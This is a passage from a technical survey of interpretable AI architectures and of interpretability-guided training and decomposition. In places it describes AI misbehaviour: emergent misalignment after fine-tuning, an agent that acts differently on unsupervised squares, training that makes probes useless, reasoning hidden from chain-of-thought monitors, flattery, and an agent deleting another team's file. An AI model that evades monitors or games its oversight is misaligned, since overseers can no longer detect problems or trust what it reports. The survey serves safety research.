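where cⱼₗ is sense ℓ of the j-th word, αⱼₗ is a weight that depends on the context and is never negative, and the sum runs over all the words so far and all their senses. A linear step then turns o into a score for each possible next word.

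Because that step is linear, people can list the words that a sense favours, and the list is the same in any context. Nobody assigned meanings to the senses, but many specialised during training. One sense of "science" favours "fiction" and "denial", another favours "replication" and "citation", and a third favours "settled".

The tenth sense of many job titles, such as "nurse" and "CEO", favoured the stereotypical pronoun. On prompts like "My CEO said that", the Backpack gave the more likely of "he" and "she" an average of 4.34 times the probability of the other. Setting the job title's tenth sense to zero reduced this ratio to 2.88, and tuning the reduction for each job brought it to 2.16. When the researchers removed an estimated gender direction from the job titles in an ordinary transformer, the ratio fell only from 7.02 to 6.72. The bias that remained in the Backpack must come through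 other sense vectors and their weights, which still depend on the job title.

An ordinary transformer with 124 million parameters computes those weights, and nobody can see why it gave one sense more weight than another. Hewitt and colleagues believe that no architecture is inherently interpretable, including Backpacks. Their largest model, with 170 million parameters, predicted text about as well as the 124-million-parameter transformer alone, but did worse on a grammar test (76.3% against 81.9%).

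Later work has mostly put the sense vectors to use. *Model Editing with Canonical Examples* (2024) corrects a model by retraining a few chosen sense vectors, and *Multilinguality as Sense Adaptation* (2026) uses sense vectors to adapt a model to new languages. The 2026 paper also notes that they are not discrete, interpretable categories.

Converting an existing model is harder. *Sense Representations Are Inducible Interfaces* (2026) shows that an average of a few sense vectors cannot capture all the information in the final state of SmolLM2-360M, a language model with 360 million parameters. The number of senses used in the conversion could capture only about 85% of the variation in that state, and capturing 99% would take 697 dimensions. A converted model can therefore expose its senses and still fail as a language model. The paper proposes adding the senses beside the normal output path,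 which protects the predictions but lets part of each prediction bypass the senses.

### Codebook features

A Backpack's senses appear only at the output. Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman (2023), in *Codebook Features*, put readable units inside every layer. They took trained transformers, added a codebook (a learned list of vectors, called codes) after the attention heads or MLP blocks, and continued training. At each codebook, the model does the following:

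1. It computes its activations as usual.
2. It measures how closely the direction of those activations matches each code.
3. It adds up the k best-matching codes and passes on the sum instead of the original activations.

A code is either on or off, so its strength can't carry hidden information, whereas the strength of the "sports" concept could reveal gender. The choice of which other codes are on can still carry extra information, so this protection weakens as k grows.

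Tamkin and colleagues first tested the method on a task in which they knew what the network had to represent. They invented a machine with 100 numbered states, each of which could be followed by only ten others, and trained a small transformer on its sequences. Individual codes came to stand for individual states. When a state's code was on, the machine was in that state 97.1% of the time, compared with 70.5% for the best single neurons. Swapping one state's codes for another's made the network predict as if the machine were in the other state, so the codes affected the output.

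This version, with k = 1, was the easiest to read, but only 64% of the moves it generated were legal, compared with 97% for the original network. Raising k to 128 increased the share to 96%, but a reader then has to interpret 128 codes at each point.

The same trade-off appeared in language models. An ordinary 410-million-parameter model had a loss of 2.41 on Wikipedia articles. With codebooks on its attention heads and k = 8, the loss rose to 2.74, about the same as an ordinary 160-million-parameter model's. The codes gave good control over the topic of generated text. Forcing the football codes on raised the share of texts that mentioned football from 7.5% to 95%. But a code's meaning can be hard to infer from the words that activate it. One code for fighting activated on "the" but not on the adjacent word "quarrel".

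Codebooks make the units readable but not the steps between them. Each layer still uses dense weights to turn the codes it receives into new ones.

Much recent work uses codebooks to explain existing models. *Vector Quantized Latent Concepts* (2026) learns a codebook from the activations of a frozen model. *Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models* (2025) found that the word "entertainment" matched one code in a negative film review and another in a positive one. As with sparse autoencoders, the original model runs without these codes.

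*NCP-ArchPreview Technical Report* (2026) builds codebooks into a language model but designs them for capacity, which does not guarantee that people can read them. The model's middle layers group tokens into "concepts" and predict the next concept from learned entries. To fit more concepts into a small codebook, the design cuts each vector into segments and gives each segment its own list of entries. Eight segments with 64 entries each, for example, would allow 64⁸, or about 280 trillion, combinations. The model also blends entries in varying proportions, which brings back the in-between values that Tamkin and colleagues had removed.

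### When an expert has a single role

In a mixture of experts, each group of neurons is a small network called an expert. A router scores the experts for each token and sends the token to the few with the highest scores. The model then adds up their outputs, weighted by score. If every expert had one clear function, the router's choices would be a readable record of how the model handled each token. Models that already have experts could produce this record with almost no extra computation.

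Two studies from 2026 disagree about whether experts have such jobs. *The Expert Strikes Back* reports that experts do narrow tasks, such as closing brackets in the typesetting language LaTeX. For each expert, a language model read the 20 passages in which the expert had its strongest effect and wrote a one-sentence label. Another run of the model then used the label to pick out new passages. Most labels got an F1 score above 0.8, where 1 means no misses and no false alarms.

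In *RouterInterp*, Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) used sparse autoencoders to find, for each expert, the 20 concepts that best predicted when the router would choose it. They grouped the concepts by meaning into about 50 clusters. If an expert had only one job, all 20 of its concepts should fall in the same cluster, while 20 random concepts would be spread over about 17. In OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, the average was 11.3 clusters per expert. One expert handled spices and herbs as well as instructions to the C/C++ compiler.

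When Lasy and colleagues tried the other study's labelling method in their own test, it scored only 0.38 on gpt-oss-20b. Their test was stricter about what counted as a match, and it was not limited to passages where an expert had its strongest effect. The scores also depend on the share of positive passages, which was half in the other study and 15% in theirs. A scorer that always answered "yes" would have got 0.67 in the other study's test and 0.26 in theirs. A label can therefore correctly describe what an expert does where its effect is strongest but miss its other functions. Lasy and colleagues' test is more relevant to a safety check, because a label could leave out a dangerous function.

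Text contains far more narrow subjects than a layer has experts (32 in gpt-oss-20b), so subjects have to share experts. Lasy and colleagues give two reasons why unrelated subjects end up in the same expert. Subjects that rarely occur in the same text can share an expert with little interference, much as concepts share neurons in superposition. Training also rewards the router for using all the experts equally. If a batch of training text covers only a few subjects, the router has to spread each of them over many experts.

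The neurons within an expert may still be easy to understand, with one for compiler instructions and another for spices. *The Expert Strikes Back* found that single neurons in experts often identify a concept better than those in dense models, especially when the router uses a small fraction of the experts. The router also uses some experts whatever the subject, a group that *The Illusion of Specialization* (2026) calls a "standing committee".

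An expert is more likely to have a single role when the model has many experts. In *MONET*, Park, Ahn and colleagues (2025) built models with 262,144 experts in each layer and added a training loss that favors decisive routing. To save memory, they assembled each expert from two halves, with 512 versions of each half, so editing one version of a half changes 512 experts. Their largest model, with 4.1 billion parameters, averaged 51.1% on eight benchmarks, compared with 52.0% for an ordinary model of similar size.

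The labels given to experts still need checking. An expert that Park and colleagues labelled "chemical compounds" responds to the O in HClO, but also to the F in "Formula F2" in what appears to be a text about nutrition.

In *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable*, Yang, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) built experts with ReLU, which leaves many neurons at zero, and a router that gives priority to the experts predicted to have the fewest active neurons. The resulting model predicted text slightly better than GPT-2. Just assigning each expert a role is less reliable. *Does Role Specialization Matter for Explanation Faithfulness in Mixture-of-Experts?* (2026) points out that experts with different assigned roles can still learn heavily overlapping representations.

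### Bilinear layers

The designs so far give people units to read, but the calculation that connects the units stays in dense weights. Bilinear layers make that calculation easier to analyse. In most of today's language models, each neuron in an MLP block computes two weighted sums of its inputs, passes one through a nonlinear function g, and multiplies the results. A bilinear layer leaves out g:

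ordinary gated neuron = (w·x) × g(v·x)
bilinear neuron = (w·x) × (v·x)

Without g, people can multiply out the whole layer as in school algebra. Suppose x₁ is 1 inside a string of code and x₂ is 1 at a quotation mark, and both are otherwise 0. One neuron computes x₁(x₁ + x₂), another computes x₁(x₂ − x₁), and the layer adds the two. Neither neuron has an obvious purpose, but the sum is

x₁² + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂ − x₁² = 2x₁x₂

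which is nonzero only at a quotation mark inside a string. The layer detects a combination that neither neuron detects alone, and the weights reveal this without anyone running the model.

Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, did this for real layers. For any chosen output, the coefficients of all the pairs of inputs form a square table. A standard technique, eigendecomposition, rewrites that table as a sum of separate patterns:

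output = λ₁(u₁·x)² + λ₂(u₂·x)² + …

Each u is a direction in the input, and its λ says how strongly that direction raises or lowers the output. In toy tasks, image classifiers and language models, researchers found that a few interpretable patterns could describe much of what the weights did. An earlier paper, *Weight-based Decomposition* (2024), reports that the patterns are clearer if training adds noise and keeps the weights small.

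An explanation read from a bilinear layer's weights covers every input to the layer, including kinds that developers never tested. Sparse autoencoders learn from a sample of activations, so they may not describe a model well on text unlike that sample. This is the strongest reason for developers worried about behaviour outside their tests to consider bilinear layers.

The analysis doesn't show what the inputs mean, however. In the example, someone already knew that x₁ stood for "inside a string". Deep networks are also harder to analyze because each bilinear layer can multiply together the products from the layer before, so ten in a row can produce terms with 1,024 factors. *When Are Two Networks the Same?* (2026) notes that the full table of coefficients for a deep network can be impractical to write out, although researchers can store it layer by layer and still calculate some properties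 of the whole.

According to the same paper, bilinear transformers perform about as well as standard ones on language tasks, but Yang and colleagues class this line of work as toy-scale experiments. Developers also can't apply the algebra to existing models. *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026) explains that no equivalent form exists while g is present, and that getting a bilinear layer requires training from scratch.

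### Choosing between them

The choice depends on what developers need to find out. For the agent that deleted another team's file, a codebook might contain a code for "in use", and bilinear layers would make it easier to follow how one layer combined that information with the rest. A Backpack would show only which words contributed to the command, and an expert's label would probably be too broad.

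Experts are the only one of these structures widely used in large models, but their readability is the most disputed. Models built with the other structures have far fewer than the 8 billion parameters that Ismail and colleagues reached with a concept bottleneck.

| Structure | Readable part | Hidden part | Evidence | Largest model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backpack | What each sense of a word adds to the output | Why the model gives a sense more or less weight | Turning down one sense reduced gender bias | 170 million parameters |
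| Codebook | Which codes are on at each codebook | How one layer's codes produce the next layer's | Swapping codes changed predicted states and topics | 410 million |
| Experts | Which experts handle each token, and sometimes what they do | Experts' other jobs and most of their internal computation | Labels fit experts' strongest effects, but routing mixes unrelated subjects | 30 billion for labelling existing experts; 4.1 billion for a readable design |
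| Bilinear layers | How a layer combines pairs of inputs | What the inputs mean, and how many layers act together | Interpretable patterns in the weights on toy, image and language tasks | Small research models |

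## Using interpretability to choose what training teaches

Codebooks, concept layers and sparse weights all change the model itself. Developers can instead keep an ordinary architecture and make the training interpretable. They would see what the model is about to learn from a piece of text and decide whether they want it to learn that.

An early version of this idea appears in *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety*. Olah proposed giving a model feedback on its process as well as its output, through an extra term in the loss or the reward:

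training score = score for the output + weight × score for the process

This is similar to teachers asking students to show their work, except that the work here is the model's internal computation rather than steps it writes out. In CoinRun, the agent could get a lower process score for steering that didn't depend on the coin, even on levels where running right earned full points. In discussing the proposal, Olah and several colleagues had already warned that developers who train a model to look right through an interpretability tool may get a model whose computation looks right but isn't.

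### Splitting an update into concepts

Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, an essay from February 2026, develops the idea into a plan for training, which the company calls intentional design. Its example is a text that works through some basic mathematics in pirate speech. A model trained on many such texts gets better at mathematics and also learns to talk like a pirate all the time. Ordinary training offers no way to accept one lesson and refuse the other. Intentional design would do so in three steps:

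1. **Split the update into labelled concepts.** At each token, the gradient shows which change to the residual stream would lower the loss. A sparse autoencoder supplies a list of directions with labels. For each one, a program measures how well the direction agrees with that change, multiplies by how active the concept is, and averages over the text. The result is a list of what the text would strengthen. In Goodfire's example it includes encouraging language and phrases that begin with "So", which have little to do with either mathematics or pirates.
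2. **Decide which concepts to learn.** A person might write, "I wish you would stop talking like a pirate." In a large training run, a language model with a written set of principles could decide for every text.
3. **Change the update to match.** The model learns the mathematics without the pirate speech. Developers might even reverse the pirate part, so that the same text trains the habit out of the model.

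Goodfire admits that developers could handle the pirate case more simply by writing new examples in plain English. Its method is meant for lessons that nobody anticipated, and it needs no extra data. But the list of concepts is only as good as the autoencoder, and the model still learns anything in the update that matches no labelled concept. Goodfire thinks the hardest problem may be that labels can go out of date, because a concept's meaning may drift as training changes the model.

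### Why deleting the unwanted direction fails

Goodfire reports that deleting the pirate direction from every update, the obvious way to carry out the third step, doesn't work. The training text still consists of pirate words, so any other change that makes those words more likely will lower the loss.

Suppose that two quantities inside the model, p and q, both raise the score of pirate words, and that the autoencoder has identified only p:

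score of pirate words = 3p + q

Both p and q start at 0, and fitting the text requires a score of 6. Ordinary training changes p three times as fast as q and stops at p = 1.8 and q = 0.6. If developers delete p's part of every update, only q changes. Training then takes longer and ends at q = 6, but the model talks like a pirate as much as it does after ordinary training.

*Shifting the Gradient* (Grant, Gillioz and colleagues, 2026) tests the deletion on a real model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which is open and has 7 billion weights. The researchers fine-tuned it on malicious answers. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller set of data. A language model rated the fine-tuned model's answers for "evil" on a scale from 0 to 100. The score was 90.0 after ordinary fine-tuning and 89.6 when the researchers removed the evil direction from the gradient at every layer.

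### Supplying the trait from outside

In 2025, Chen and colleagues introduced a less obvious remedy called preventative steering. Developers add the unwanted trait to the model's activations during fine-tuning, then stop when training ends.

To do this they need a persona vector, a direction that stands for a trait. They collect answers that show the trait and answers that show its opposite, average the model's activations over each set, and subtract one average from the other. During fine-tuning, at one layer,

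activations = ordinary activations + strength × persona vector

In the pirate example, adding 2 to p by hand supplies the whole score of 6. The weights then have nothing to learn from the pirate words, so the pirate speech disappears once the developers stop adding to p. If they add 3 instead, the score is 9, which is too high, and training pushes the weights away from pirate speech. Grant and colleagues measured the same reversal in real models, where adding the persona vector made the gradient push against the trait instead of towards it. This helps explain why the method can also weaken a trait that a model already has.

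Preventative steering lowered the evil score from 91.7 to 33.3. A random vector of the same size barely lowered it, so the vector's direction matters. On a smaller model, the method lowered the pirate-speech score from 95.2 to 2.5. It lowered the hallucination score only from 99.3 to 86.0.

The method can also block lessons that developers want. Grant and colleagues repeated the evil experiment with every training answer in capital letters, a harmless habit that a selective method should let the model learn. Without steering, 99.4% of the model's text was in capitals, compared with only 50.8% with steering. Stronger steering removed nearly all of the evil behavior but also blocked the capitals.

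Standard tests of ability can miss other side effects. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) applied the method to three models at a range of strengths. Scores on a general knowledge test never varied by more than 2.1 percentage points for the same model and trait. But when they steered one model against hallucination, the share of harmful requests that succeeded on one benchmark fell from 72.3% to 4.4%, while the hallucination score was still 77.3%. The drop in harmful responses was welcome, though it may only have undone damage from the fine-tuning data. Steering another model against sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) raised the share of successful harmful requests on the same benchmark from 8.2% to 11.9%, though a different benchmark showed a slight improvement. Each of these figures comes from a single run.

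### Training without a concept

In concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT), developers remove the unwanted concept from the model's activations during training, which is the opposite of preventative steering. The model therefore has to learn its task without using that concept. Deleting a direction from the updates, by contrast, leaves the concept available for making predictions.

This should work best when there is more than one way to learn the task. If an agent in CoinRun couldn't use the concept "towards the right", training would push it to learn where the coin is. Pirate text has no such alternative, because predicting pirate words requires learning something about how pirates talk.

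Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Adapters*, compared CAFT with other methods in nine experiments. In each, the training data taught one trait the researchers wanted and one they didn't. In one experiment, they trained a model on harmful advice about extreme sports, written in French. They wanted it to learn to answer in French without developing emergent misalignment, which is broad misbehaviour that follows training on a narrow set of bad examples. On average, CAFT did worse than the best methods, while preventative steering was among the better existing ones. The researchers' own method had the best averages. They train a small add-on to show the unwanted trait, attach it while the model learns from the mixed data, and then remove it. Results varied so much between experiments that the size of this method's advantage is uncertain.

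Developers can also leave a concept in place and penalise the model for strengthening it. In *BLOCK-EM*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) searched a sparse autoencoder for concepts that caused misalignment when they steered a normal model one way and reduced it when they steered a misaligned model the other way. They chose 20. During fine-tuning, a frozen copy of the original model read the same text, and the loss included a penalty for each concept that had moved in the harmful direction:

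penalty = (activation now − activation in the frozen copy)²

The example is for a concept whose activation rises with misalignment, and the penalty is zero if the activation hasn't risen. Across six fine-tuning tasks, the method reduced emergent misalignment by an average of 93%, and the models learned the tasks only about 4% less well. But when Ustaomeroglu and Qu trained for longer, the misalignment gradually came back. It stayed lower when they searched again and added the new concepts to the list, so longer training may require penalizing more concepts.

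### Choosing where a lesson goes

Gradient routing confines what a network learns from certain training data to one part of the network. Developers label that data and use a mask to limit the updates from it to neurons they have chosen. If they don't want the network to keep what it learned from that data, they delete those neurons afterwards.

Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) found in *Gradient Routing* that the labels didn't have to be complete. They trained a 303-million-weight model so that the word "California" could update only one number in the middle layers of the residual stream. That number also came to represent Oregon, Sacramento and other related words they hadn't routed. They attribute this to what they call absorption, in which neurons that have learned a topic from labelled data also help predict unlabelled text about it, so training puts less pressure on the rest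 of the network to learn it.

Another of their experiments deals more directly with an agent's goals. The researchers wanted an agent on a grid to finish at a diamond rather than a ghost. The reward could distinguish the two only when the square where the agent finished was under supervision, and the agent could see whether it was. Ordinary training taught the agent to avoid supervised ghosts and go to nearby unsupervised ones. With gradient routing, the supervised episodes trained one module for diamonds and another for ghosts, and the researchers then used only the diamond module. At 5% supervision, this agent did about as well as agents trained by other methods with six times as much. But the grid had only 25 squares, and a more complicated agent might not behave sensibly with a module missing.

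Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, used a stricter version on a 254-million-weight model trained on Wikipedia. They let biology articles update only certain weights, then set those weights to zero. Restoring the model's knowledge of biology took 92 million tokens of fine-tuning, compared with 13 million after a standard method for making a finished model forget. Training on everything else became 6% less efficient.

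Gradient routing lets developers know which weights hold a model's knowledge of biology, because they chose where training would put it. Unlike a circuit, it doesn't show how those weights work. Developers also need to know in advance which knowledge to separate.

### Finding the lessons before training

These methods can block an unwanted trait only after someone has noticed it. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, look for such traits in preference data, pairs of answers to the same prompt with one marked as better. They run both answers through a model, use a sparse autoencoder to identify the concepts active in each, group related concepts, and find the groups more active in the preferred answers. Training on the data should strengthen those groups.

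They tested this on Dolci, a public dataset of about 260,000 pairs. The predicted changes matched the changes after training with an R² of 0.9, where 1 is a perfect fit. Predictions about how the model would respond to a particular kind of prompt were less accurate, with an R² of 0.58.

Few developers would have thought to test for some of the lessons. According to Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging*, Dolci taught models to comply with harmful requests presented as fiction, to invent web links on sensitive subjects, and to flatter people who asked nonsensical questions about physics. Goodfire could remove the loss of safety while keeping most of the performance gain, but it only partly corrected the invented links and the flattery.

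One of the corrections subtracts a concept's score from the reward:

new reward = old reward − strength × concept score

The model then gets less reward for an answer that scores well only because it flatters the user. Developers can change the training data instead of the reward. *Patterning* (2026) calculates how to reweight training examples so that the model develops a chosen internal structure.

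### Rewards from a frozen copy

Goodfire's most detailed test of intentional design is an attempt to reduce hallucinations. Checking a long answer means looking up dozens of claims, which is impractical for every answer in a training run. *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) used probes instead, on the theory that a model's activations often carry information about whether a claim is true.

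They worked with Gemma-3-12B, an open model from Google. A larger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, searched the web to label claims in Gemma's answers as supported or not, and graded attempts to correct them. The researchers trained four probes to predict these judgements from Gemma's activations. Training then went like this:

1. One probe finds the factual claims in an answer, and another estimates the chance that each is a hallucination.
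2. If the chance is high, the model has to maintain the claim, retract it or correct it.
3. A frozen copy of the original Gemma reads the response. One probe scores retractions and another scores corrections, using the copy's activations.
4. That score, multiplied by ratings for legibility and relevance, is the reward. Reinforcement learning updates the model but never the copy.

The copy matters because the model in training can't alter the activations that the reward probes read except by writing something different.

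The finished system produced 58% fewer hallucinations than the original model, but most of that reduction came from the probes and corrections running while it wrote. The trained model without them produced 10% fewer. Inserting corrections into the answer in progress made the rest of the answer more accurate, which added 35 percentage points, and the corrected claims themselves added 13. Gemma without this training, but with the same monitoring and inserted corrections, produced roughly 31% fewer. Computing the rewards with probes for the first 300 training steps cost about $3,800, and the researchers estimate that using Gemini instead would have cost $344,000.

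Prasad and colleagues then checked for ways in which the result could be misleading:

- **Fewer claims.** A model can avoid errors by saying less, but the trained model still made 63.4 claims per answer, compared with 63.6 before.
- **Lost abilities.** Most benchmark scores hardly changed. The largest drop was from 69.2 to 67.2, on a test of general knowledge.
- **Worse writing.** In a blind comparison of 1,000 pairs of answers, Gemini preferred the trained model's 50.9% of the time.
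- **Spoiled probes.** The reward probes worked about as well on the trained model's activations as on the frozen copy's. The probes that look for hallucinations also still worked. When they flagged a claim they were right about 85% of the time, although they caught only 56% of the hallucinations.

Gemini supplied the labels for the probes and also judged the final results, so if it consistently misjudged some kind of claim, the model could have learned the same mistake without lowering its score. The researchers checked samples by hand, which reduces this risk. They say the probes might become unreliable with more training.

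### Keeping an independent check

That last possibility is the main reason some safety researchers oppose the whole approach. In 2025, Zvi Mowshowitz, a commentator on AI, called training with interpretability "the Most Forbidden Technique". *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (2026) quotes the argument that developers need these tools to discover when a model is misbehaving, so they should train only on its outputs. Goodfire acknowledges that simple versions of training against a probe can make the probe useless and leave the unwanted behaviour in place.

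Developers keep exam questions out of a model's training data because a good score is no longer evidence that the model understands the subject if it has practised on the questions. A commenter on *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* (2026) applies the same reasoning to safety, arguing that interpretability has to remain the "held-out test set for alignment".

Neel Nanda, the interpretability researcher who wrote that post, doesn't know whether frontier developers would be right to use such methods, but thinks it would clearly be a mistake not to research them. He also points out that the methods would be very awkward to fit into how companies now train frontier models, so neither the benefits nor the dangers are imminent.

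The *In (highly contingent!) defense* post defends the research with an example from the human brain. People feel distress when they believe a friend is suffering, even if the friend is far away and out of sight. Some of the brain's rewards therefore seem to depend on its internal states, and compassion is one of the results. This suggests that rewarding internal states can produce good motives, but it doesn't address the objection that developers might no longer be able to tell if the training had gone wrong.

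The objection also applies more to some methods than to others. Gradient routing relies on data labels and doesn't use the interpretability tools. Preventative steering does use one, and Grant and colleagues' measurements give reason for caution about reusing it after training. The trained model's activations were less far along the evil vector than the original model's, but its answers still scored 33.3 for evil, so using that vector as a detector would have given false reassurance.

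Goodfire suggests training with one set of tools and testing with another. A training tool has to run on every batch of data, so it must use little computing power, as a sparse autoencoder does. A test before release can use far more. It might use AI agents that investigate the model at length, or activation oracles, which are models that answer questions about another model's activations.

Using separate tools for training and testing helps little if both sets rest on the same assumptions. Most of today's successful tools assume that a model represents concepts as directions that combine in a simple way, and they could all miss a computation that doesn't fit this description. Suppose that a training tool and a testing tool each miss 10% of dangerous flaws. If their misses are unrelated, 1% of flaws escape both, but up to 10% can escape if the tools tend to miss the same flaws. Goodfire acknowledges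 this limit and puts more hope in agents and oracles, which can recognise a wider range of patterns. But it describes all such solutions as hypothetical and says they need extensive testing before anyone uses them on a frontier model.

An interpretability test loses some of its value if developers keep retraining until a model passes, even if they never use the test in training. Suppose every version has a dangerous flaw and the test misses it 10% of the time, independently for each version. The chance that at least one of seven versions passes is 1 − 0.9⁷, or about 52%.

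## Moving the work into steps, programs and knowledge that people can read

The methods described so far leave the work inside a neural network and are meant to make the network or its training easier to understand. Developers can also move some of the work out of the network by dividing a task into steps with written results, converting the network into ordinary code, or learning the knowledge stored in it and doing the task themselves.

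### Dividing a task into steps

In 2022, the research organisation Ought argued that developers should supervise how an AI system does a task instead of rewarding it for good results. Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its modules and the plan for deploying it, although they had no record of similar telescopes to go by. Ought wanted people to have the same kind of reason to trust AI. Its main example is a search of the scientific literature by someone who wonders whether to take iron supplements:

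1. Clarify the question, including the kind of iron and the hoped-for benefit.
2. Search for studies that might answer it.
3. Ask of each study whether it addresses the question, whether its participants resembled this person, whether it is a randomised trial or a meta-analysis of such trials, and whether its risk of bias is acceptable.
4. Discard every study that fails one of these checks.
5. Summarise the rest, or relax the question and search again if none are left.

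Each step makes sense on its own. A person can check whether a study was randomised without knowing the final answer, so developers can train a separate network for each step on examples of people doing that step well. People still can't read the inside of each network, but its task is small and they can read its output.

Ought expected this approach to let developers use AI for tasks whose results arrive too late to train on, such as judging what a policy will do over 30 years. It also expected that the system would have no final score to game. The task in which an agent deleted another team's file from the build cache could be divided into three steps. The first would list the files, the second would find out who was using each, and the third would receive only unused files to delete. If the second step made a mistake, someone could still lose their work, but the record would show which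 step had failed.

Giving a system's parts sensible names doesn't guarantee that people can understand what the parts pass to each other. The game-playing system MuZero has one network that turns observations into a "state", one that predicts how an action changes the state, and one that evaluates the state and suggests actions. Training adjusts all three together to choose better moves, so the state they exchange doesn't have to describe the game in any way a person would recognise.

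Any divided system can also become misleading if its developers start training the parts together. Suppose the network that extracts passages from studies learns that a certain irrelevant sentence makes the summarising network more likely to give the right answer. It will start passing that sentence on, so the extracts will no longer contain only relevant passages, as they appear to. Ought conceded that developers can almost always improve a chosen measure of performance by training the parts together, and that networks trained end to end had already outperformed structured systems for vision and language. It hoped that an advanced divided system could protect itself by having one part reject any change that blurred the others' roles, though it thought this would be harder to achieve than training for results.

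In 2022, Ought thought that either supervising a system's steps or training it on results could become the dominant approach. Developers of frontier models have since relied heavily on reinforcement learning with checkable answers, which rewards results. Systems built from separate parts still have a commercial advantage where many products can share a part. For example, a company that builds robot arms may find it cheaper to reuse a general vision network than to train everything from scratch. Ought also expected that if early advanced systems caused trouble, people would switch to supervised steps for the most dangerous uses, provided that someone had already worked out how to build systems that way.

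### Reasoning in writing

A model's chain of thought is a partial version of the same idea. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) call it a unique opportunity for safety because people can check the text for signs that a model intends to misbehave. They add that this monitoring misses some misbehaviour.

One reason is that a model doesn't have to put all its reasoning into the text. In Ought's design, each step receives only what the earlier steps wrote. When a single model writes out its reasoning, its attention heads can also copy information from the activations at earlier tokens, including information that never appeared in the words. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. It found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could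 solve mathematics problems this way that take a strong student about 40 minutes, compared with about 6 minutes for earlier models.

### Converting a network into code

People have to know how to do a task before they can divide it into steps. If they don't, they can let training find a method, convert the trained network into a program, and run the program instead of the network.

Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, built an automatic system for doing this, called MIPS. It works on recurrent networks, which read their input one item at a time and keep a list of numbers as a memory:

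1. MIPS searches for the smallest network that does the task perfectly.
2. It simplifies the network's weights, for example by rounding those that are almost whole numbers.
3. It looks for a pattern in the memory. In a network that adds two binary numbers, 10,000 recorded memory states formed four tight clusters, which is what two yes-or-no values would produce.
4. It lists what follows from every combination of memory and input, finds the simplest formulas that fit the list, and puts them into a Python program.

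For the adding network, the two values turned out to be the digit to write down and the digit to carry. Starting from the right-hand column, the program does this:

new digit = 1 if an odd number of the old carry and the two input digits are 1, otherwise 0
new carry = 1 if at least two of those three are 1, otherwise 0

This is the column addition that children learn at school, and anyone can check that it is right. In every column,

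new digit + 2 × new carry = old carry + first input digit + second input digit

Each of the three quantities on the right is 0 or 1, so there are only eight cases, and the equation holds in all of them. If every column is right, the whole sum is right, however long the numbers are. Michaud and colleagues confirmed this with Dafny, a programming language that can check proofs, though they had to do some of the work by hand.

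Flint wouldn't trust a sorting network based on tests alone, because any set of tests covers lists only up to some length, while a proof can cover every length. Proofs are easier to give for code because its variables take exact values and every line has a fixed meaning, whereas the network's memory held decimals that were only roughly in the right place. But the proof applies to the program, so it protects users only if developers release the program instead of the network. Someone also has to define exactly what a correct output is, which is easy for addition but which nobody knows how to do for good advice.

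MIPS solved 32 of 62 small tasks. GPT-4 Turbo, which had to write a program from examples of inputs and outputs, solved 30, but missed 13 that MIPS solved. GPT-4 Turbo is now long out of date, so MIPS's 30 failures are more useful to look at than the comparison. The researchers included only tasks that their networks could do perfectly, so in every failure MIPS was unable to convert a working network. Some networks' memories were too noisy to sort into whole numbers. Other networks, such as those that found the most common number in a list, seemed to use values between whole numbers.

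### From transformers to three-line programs

More recent work does the same for transformers. *Weights to Code* (2026) extracts readable programs from a Discrete Transformer, a variant designed to make this possible. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (Huang, Bakalova and colleagues, 2026) starts from small, ordinary transformers. RASP is a family of programming languages whose operations mirror those of a transformer, such as selecting earlier tokens and combining the information they hold.

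The method first translates the whole network into code, with a separate variable for every route that information can take through the layers. The translation is exact if a rescaling step in each layer behaves like a fixed multiplication. The number of routes grows exponentially with depth, so a four-layer network that finds the most frequent character in a string became a program of 16,201,616 lines. The method then removes code that hardly affects the answers and, where it can, replaces tables of learned numbers with simple rules such as "the same token". For this network, three lines remained. They calculate how often each character has occurred, use the frequencies as scores, and turn the scores into a prediction. A one-layer network trained on the same task started as 56 lines and was reduced to an equivalent program.

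Some of the other programs are nearly as short. One network had learned which symbols can come next in a string of brackets nested up to four deep. Its program tracks the proportions of opening and closing brackets, allows another closing bracket only if opening brackets outnumber closing ones so far, and allows the string to end only when the two are equal. Networks for two other depths used more complicated versions of the same method, giving the two kinds of bracket different weights for no obvious reason.

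Huang and colleagues trained their networks on short inputs and tested them on inputs up to three times as long. They counted a program as a success if it gave the same answers as the network, at every position that mattered, for at least 90% of inputs. On eight algorithmic tasks, such as sorting and copying, the method could convert the networks that handled the longer inputs into programs. It also worked for 9 of the 14 formal languages (sets of strings defined by exact rules) on which a network handled the longer inputs. It failed for every network that did not handle them.

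This suggests that developers could treat a failed conversion as a warning that a network relies on shortcuts. The warning would be unreliable, because conversion also failed for five of the networks that handled longer inputs. Even after a successful conversion, a program that matches the network on 90% of inputs may be wrong on the other 10%, so developers who wanted to release the program would have to test or verify it separately.

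### Code that nobody can read

Huang and colleagues doubt that a whole language model would reduce to a simple program, because its training data is so varied. But it might contain short programs for particular tasks, such as copying, where the model finds an earlier occurrence of the current word and repeats whatever came after it. Researchers have found attention heads that do this in real language models.

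Olah was more hopeful about converting entire networks. According to *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety*, he thought that enough effort could turn a network into faithful code that people could understand, though the code might be as large as the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. The kernel has tens of millions of lines. Programmers can work on it because other programmers divided it into parts, gave the parts meaningful names and wrote explanations, all of which code extracted from a network lacks.

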